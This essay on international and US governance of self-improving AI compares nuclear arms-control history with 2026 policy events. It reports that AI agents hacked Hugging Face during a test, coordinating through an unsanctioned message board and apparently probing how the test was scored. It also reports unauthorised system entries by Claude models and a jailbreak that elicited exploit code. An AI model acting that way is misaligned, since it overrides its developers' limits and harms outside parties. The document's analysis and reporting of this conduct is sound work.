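Secrecy also distorted American judgement. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that this effort covered 97% of output, and few people knew enough to challenge him. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth. Officials who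 expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required substantial concessions.

Distrust grew throughout the negotiations. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and the American and Soviet governments quarrelled over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey. The Soviets expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN authority.

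Zaidi and Dafoe think that several of these causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he did not appear to fear an arms race. Most American policymakers were not very worried about one either. In terms of the two-state game, both governments rated the danger of racing as low. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have helped. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or leaders far more afraid of the race.

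The Baruch Plan is only one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Its failure is weak evidence that international ownership cannot work, because neither government wanted an agreement enough to test the design. The episode is better evidence of how a leading power behaves when it expects its lead to last. It also shows that an extreme proposal can become official policy within months of a shock.

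### A single project for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) applies the idea of international ownership to AI. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced models. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total computation a run uses. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track the size of the jobs they run. Members would also control chips, much as the Baruch Plan proposed to control uranium in 1946. They would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

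MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the abilities of models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023, with systems they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. The facility would have no internet connection, its staff could not join similar projects after leaving, and it might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power.

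Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave political feasibility aside, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first ban large training runs at home and later turn their bans into a treaty. This would not need universal consent at the start, but these countries would restrain themselves before they knew whether China would follow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, bases its proposal on what the US government might accept. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began operating communications satellites in the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone.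 Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

The plan includes a direct limit on recursive self-improvement. Members would need permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, and overseers would check that the new model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI R&D. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested less than three years earlier, which shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

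The United States could have a larger share of the votes than its 52% of the shares. Companies could buy some or all of a 23% block of shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole block and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, just over two thirds. Only the separate consent of the other founders would then restrain it on major decisions.

Forethought argues that the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips by joining. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, though Forethought concedes that many such threats seem unlikely today. Under its proposal, China could join later but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours an American-led project with allies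 and calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable".

Both proposals make it easier for the United States to consent and harder for China, as the Baruch Plan did for the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An allied project might still stop its members from racing one another, but it would leave out China, the country most able to race against them.

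### An inspectorate instead of an owner

After the Baruch Plan failed, the UN commission ended in 1952 and governments settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026). The essay concludes that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI called for an AI body similar to the IAEA, and many others have proposed versions of it. Such an agency might inspect the chips in data centres, audit large training runs and test finished systems, but it would not build or own any models. Companies and states would keep control of their own work, so governments would give up much less than under MAGIC.

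The IAEA's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. This weakens the IAEA as a precedent for an agency governing self-improving AI, which would have to inspect the United States and China above all. Hausenloy and colleagues also object that testing a finished model may come too late, because the model could acquire dangerous abilities during training.

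Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them and to admit inspectors, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

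### Non-proliferation, verification and monopoly compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three arrangements that states might negotiate for a technology with great military value. They add a fourth possibility, in which one country wins and dominates the rest.

| Option | How it works | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A few powers keep the technology, deny it to others and share some benefits | The risks level off as the technology matures | Members of the club can keep racing |
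| Verifiable limits | States cap development and let others check | Inspectors can catch cheating early, and nobody has a large lead | Major powers may refuse the inspections |
| International monopoly | One international body controls the most advanced systems | Essential inputs are easy to control, and size brings a growing advantage | A state could capture the body, or the body could abuse its power |

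Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible option, though they think it is too soon to know which would work best. Powerful states like it because it preserves their position. It needs less inspection because tracking goods that cross borders is easier than monitoring what happens inside a country. Cheating is also less tempting because the tenth country to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

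Non-proliferation limited the nuclear danger partly because extra warheads added little once a country could retaliate after any attack, so the superpowers could agree to limit them. The benefits of further improving AI may not level off in this way. A non-proliferation club for AI would also presumably include the United States and China, so this option, the most feasible of the three, would not restrain the race between them.

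Verifiable limits would cover that race. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control since 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States banned biological weapons in 1972, for example, but nuclear weapons already offered a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences the same year, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable. The exception for weapons with substitutes is broad, and presumably covers the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, which has an intrusive inspection system. Still, a government that regards AI as decisive will not think that AI has a substitute.

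Before accepting limits, a state would want to know how soon inspectors could detect cheating, how soon a cheater could gain a decisive advantage, whether anyone could intervene in between, and what position it would be in if the regime collapsed. A simple rule, such as a ban on all training runs above a certain size, is easier to check than a ban on particular uses. Limits could backfire by keeping many rivals at similar levels of capability, each close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

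An international AI monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because inspectors would have to find out whether anyone else had enough advanced chips, but not what each training run was for. If the leading states pooled their resources, their project might also get so far ahead that nobody else would try to catch up. For both reasons, Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea is worth reconsidering, despite the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan.

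### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would not suit AI. Several of the differences make a monopoly harder to establish.

In 1946 the American government controlled its atomic programme and could offer to give it away. Private companies now own the leading AI systems, so a government would have to compel them or buy them out. Emery-Xu and colleagues see one advantage in private ownership, because courts can fine a company, while states often break treaties without punishment. They expect the advantage to shrink as governments take a closer interest in AI. The commercial stakes are also much higher, because AI is already a major industry and the economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain in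 1946.

Software is harder to contain than uranium. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Better methods also reduce the computing power a developer needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power required in computer vision halved every six months. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.6 × 10^22 three years later. Systems that improve training methods could speed up this decline, and a monopoly based on chips would have to lower its compute threshold at the same pace.

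No event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated that of nuclear weapons, and the case that people could lose control of an AI system still rests partly on theory. The Baruch Plan's supporters also benefited from a public exhausted by war and the recent alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about one another than those two did and have less directly opposed interests. They wrote before the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China.

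An AI agreement would face nearly the same problem of who goes first as the Baruch Plan did. If it began with a register of all advanced chips, Washington would learn about any hidden Chinese capacity while American companies kept their models, much as it would have learned about Soviet uranium under Baruch's survey. If the companies had to hand over their models first, the United States would lose its lead before it knew what China had. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that limits are easiest to agree on before anyone pulls far ahead, because a state unsure of winning has more reason to restrain the race.

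Groves's mistake about uranium could be repeated with chips. A near-monopoly on known uranium supplies did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb about four years after Hiroshima. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling AI through chips depends on countries such as China not developing their own chip production.

### One project and one point of failure

The best argument for a monopoly is that a sole developer doesn't have to race. Safer designs may be slower and less profitable, which is a serious handicap only when there are competitors. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race, people may lose control of AI, a rival may overtake the leader, or the competition may cause a war. A monopoly that included every major power would largely remove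 the danger of being overtaken and should reduce the other two risks.

But a single project could still lose control of its system, and it might not move slowly. Forethought expects its project to build superintelligence eventually, and proposes training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. These runs would speed up AI development, which the author accepts in return for more control over when to stop. The time gained would therefore depend on who ran the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would give their project a much stricter mandate, to stop until researchers had proved the existing models safe.

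Concentrating the work would also concentrate power. A state or group of states might take over the project and exclude the others, or the organisation might seize power for itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as a possible way to end a halt on AI development, but warns that the project could become powerful relative to any single member. Mistakes would also be more serious, because there would be no independent frontier laboratory to notice them. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They would allow a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would be somewhat less secure.

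Several proposed safeguards revive the "strategic balance" of 1946. Forethought would distribute data centres among the founders and give all of them kill switches. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building the project's facilities where any major power could destroy them. These measures protect less against a country that copies the software than against one that seizes the buildings. A state that took over the atomic plants on its territory would have gained only those plants, but a state that stole a complete AI model could run it on its own chips after the project's data centres had shut down. To prevent this, Forethought would, "if technically feasible", encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use it.

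## What the US government did in 2026

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an international limit on self-improving AI would depend on whether the US government could enforce it at home. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. In September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a safety agreement that carries no penalties.

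### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he refused to stifle AI "with overly burdensome regulation". He encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

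A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide, although the government had not ordered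 this.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the specific danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

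Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) instead linked the action to a hacking incident involving China. Neither Anthropic's statements nor Kessler's reported testimony supports that explanation.

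The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to models that matter for national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

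The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied but said that such reviews were not sustainable (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Within ten days, the voluntary system of 2 June was backed by a threat. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

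### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he relied on. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

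The legal difficulty is that Anthropic had not shipped the model anywhere. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that answering a user's prompt is probably not such a release, because the user sees a reply but not the model's weights or source code. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

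Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, since a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this probably would not persuade a court, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals already exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from them to the source code.

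The second ground also fits the directive poorly, because the regulation concerns military intelligence services in a few countries, while the directive covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

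Two Democrats and two Republicans objected to the procedure in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether rival models had the same abilities, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. Kessler later confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, and said that the law did not require such a review. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with clear and fair procedures. It warned that applying Commerce's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

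The department said in its defence that it had acted quickly and then worked quickly towards a solution. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that officials had kept America in the lead "while safeguarding our security".

### What export controls leave alone

The directive is strong evidence that the US government can stop an American company from selling a model, and do so in an evening, but much weaker evidence that it could limit recursive self-improvement. The licence requirement governed foreigners' access to the models, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using both models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. That work might have slowed as a side effect of foreign staff losing access.

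Export law is designed to keep technology away from foreigners, but an agreement with China would require the United States to restrain Americans working in American data centres, which would probably take a new statute. Beijing would also have reason to doubt a promise enforced in the same way as the June restriction, which one department imposed without consulting the others and removed 18 days later under unpublished criteria. In September a coalition was still asking the administration to release its plan for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

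The pause in sales also lasted only 18 days. Anthropic used them to repair one safeguard, which was useful, but such a pause gives researchers no extra time to study the next model unless the company delays training it too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July the concern shifted from what people might do with AI models to what the models might do by themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

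OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems without authorisation during tests, and that Meta reported an incident of its own.

The details of the attack mattered as much as its scale for the politics of AI. Earlier warnings about loss of control had rested largely on theory and laboratory experiments. In this case, a large number of agents had coordinated against a real company, against their developer's intentions, and an outside investigator had described how. Governments' responses would now show whether evidence was enough to make them act, as some believed.

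### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September and signed the accord with them. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The text is about a page long. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

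1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
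4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law, but the accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would soon name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

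The executive order Trump signed the same day added no safety rules. He directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and asked Congress to write the change into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super intelligence" in the accord's title therefore means AI in general, including systems far below the superintelligence that worries researchers.

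The accord does very little to limit self-improving AI. None of its four layers restricts how much computing power a company uses for research, how capable a model may become, or how far AI may automate the building of its successors. The first layer applies during training, which is better timed than a rule that starts at release, but each company decides which results would make it stop. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the company designed them to permit almost anything.

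### The argument over self-policing

A voluntary agreement has some advantages. The executives signed this one about two months after the break-in, and they can revise their standards as they learn. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that this freedom also helps people trying to make models safer. If the companies develop workable audits, legislators can copy methods that have already been tested.

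Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a legal order. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". The government can also add pressure, as Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools showed. A company that ignored the accord might reasonably fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

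Commerce can threaten to restrict foreign access to a model, but this threat is of limited use because the accord deals mostly with how companies run themselves. A company that neglected its board committee, for example, would not have exported anything.

Critics also pointed out that the companies had conceded little, since they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to placing "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

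News on the day of the signing supported Jia's doubts. According to Basu's summary, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer is a sensible response to the kind of failure reported, because it would take such warnings to the board. But it would not help if the directors were as eager to compete as the executives, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule them.

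The signatories, or at least their allies, disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei seemed to see the agreement as a first step towards regulation, while Sacks seemed to see it as a substitute.

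### Was the warning large enough?

The summer's incidents were a small test of Chatham House's thesis that durable rules on AI may have to wait for a crisis. They led to disclosures by several companies, an investigation and a public ceremony at which the president and the main developers acknowledged that models might hack systems unprompted. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. None of this amounts to substantive, durable governance, and California's lawsuit was the only action with the force of law, as the federal government took none.

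This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because the break-in caused no deaths or economic collapse and the United States lacked the institutions that Chatham House wants in place before a crisis. No US regulator had authority over AI development, so Trump and Congress had no such regulator to give new powers to.

The episode weakens the hope that clear evidence of dangerous behaviour would by itself persuade governments to impose limits. The evidence was public and came from the developers themselves. Federal officials read it and chose the mildest response available. A defender of the administration could answer that a mild response suited a limited incident, and that a law written in August would have targeted test environments rather than more serious dangers.

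A larger incident might move the government further, but it might also push the government towards secrecy or a faster race. The June directive suggests that an emergency measure would likely be a sudden order to one company, issued under whatever law was most readily available.

### Why Congress has not passed a law

The administration opposes binding limits. At the September event, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the administration is not consistently hands-off, and it intervened against Anthropic in June. It wants to be able to act against a particular model without accepting general rules that would also limit its own discretion.

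Competition with China strengthens this view. Trump said on 29 September that the race would have a winner and a loser, and no "second place". Days earlier, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead. In terms of the two-state game, he values the lead highly and apparently considers the danger low.

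By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most ambitious proposal was a 269-page draft released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In return, it would bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years.

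That exchange divided the people who might have supported the audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies want one national rule instead of many state laws, while opponents of the freeze do not want to give up existing state laws for a federal regime that may prove weak. In mid-September, two months after the break-in, there was still no consensus and Trump was still opposed, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

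Money gives the AI industry access to policymakers. In 2025, AI executives and investors made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump already favoured rapid growth in AI, and OpenAI still had to restrict GPT-5.6 when the government asked, so the donations do not prove that the industry bought the policy. AI companies also do not all want the same regulation. Amodei has proposed a law that would bind his own company, and Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning a firm's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios in December.

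By contrast, most of the American public is worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, reported by Our World in Data, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A smaller majority, 55%, said that it would be good to slow AI development.

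A politician can share these worries without voting for a limit. Much of the organised opposition to AI has concerned data centres, which residents blame for higher electricity bills and other local costs. At the September meeting, Trump responded that the companies would help pay for schools or reduce energy costs. This might satisfy a town without changing the models trained there. A law on recursive self-improvement has no comparable local base of support, and its costs would fall on some of the richest companies in the country.

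Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects that Democratic gains in the November midterm elections could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, though they will not end the patchwork of state laws. Congressional committees can question officials and companies without the president's agreement, but a binding standard would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

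## A legal speed limit on AI that improves AI

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would limit how quickly AI can help build better AI, which the White House Accord does not do. A company that finished training a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The United States could adopt this rule without any foreign government's consent, so it avoids the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. But it would not bind China's developers, and its value depends on how much time it gains and how long one country can keep the rule in place.

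### From an open letter to a proposed law

The campaign for a limit began among the companies' staff. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate in Washington.

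Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

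In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. Progress had accelerated since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed Amodei, who feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

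He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
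3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a US law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and the fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole.

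Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The Accord leaves that decision to each company. Under the law, the government would follow a defined procedure meant to prevent the kind of arbitrary and secretive judgements Anthropic had complained about in June.

### How a waiting period would work

A legislator who wants to limit RSI has to draw a line between a model that tidies up code and a model that designs its own successor. Amodei proposes a waiting period. If a frontier model had "significantly greater capabilities" than before, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

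A waiting period closes the loophole of having staff approve every step, because it depends only on which model did the work and when that model's training ended, not on how closely people supervise the work. As Amodei words the rule, a company could sell the new model during the wait, and its staff could continue their research with older models.

The wait sets a ceiling on how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year, if each must wait before it helps to build the next. With a wait of 14 days the ceiling is 365 ÷ 14, or about 26 generations. With 60 days it is about 6, and with 90 days about 4. Companies could reach these ceilings only if everything else, including the training itself, took no time. If the other work takes *T* days per generation and the wait is *W* days, the number of generations in a year is

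365 / (T + W)

The table shows the result when the other work takes four months, and when AI has cut it to ten days.

| Wait | Ceiling per year | Other work takes 120 days | Other work takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 26 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

A wait therefore matters most if AI makes the rest of the process very fast, which is also when people would most need the time. With three generations a year, a 14-day wait would make little difference. If each generation took ten days, adding a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations by about nine tenths. Somebody who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming should see the rule as a small burden, because they would expect it to change little.

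The ceiling limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. If every generation doubled some measure of capability, four generations would multiply it by 16 and six by 64. The calculation also overstates the slowdown because it ignores the work that staff and older models would do during the wait. A longer cycle does not by itself bring Burtsev's reproduction number, R, below 1, so improvements could keep compounding at a slower rate.

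Companies could get around the rule in several ways. They could improve a model in many small steps, none of them "significant", keep training it so that the clock never clearly starts, or describe research on better models as safety work or product development. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered a similar rule in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI R&D, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error. Oppenheimer's consultants were less hopeful about a similar inspection task in 1946. Evaluators who work inside a company and can read its logs would at least be better placed than visiting inspectors.

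If a developer sold a model during the wait, the public would get it before the developer could use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because society would have more time to respond. But a foreign laboratory that bought access could use the model to improve its own systems while the developer waited, unless the developer managed to block such use.

### Anthropic's trial version

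Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. The promise does not cover safety research.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. The start moved from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely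 more than a few months ahead of one another.

Six weeks may be enough for a competitor to gain significant ground, but too little for much safety research. It may also delay dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, since Anthropic continued its other research.

### How much time the waits would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated these delays with a computer model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results for two milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI R&D, and the second is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work.

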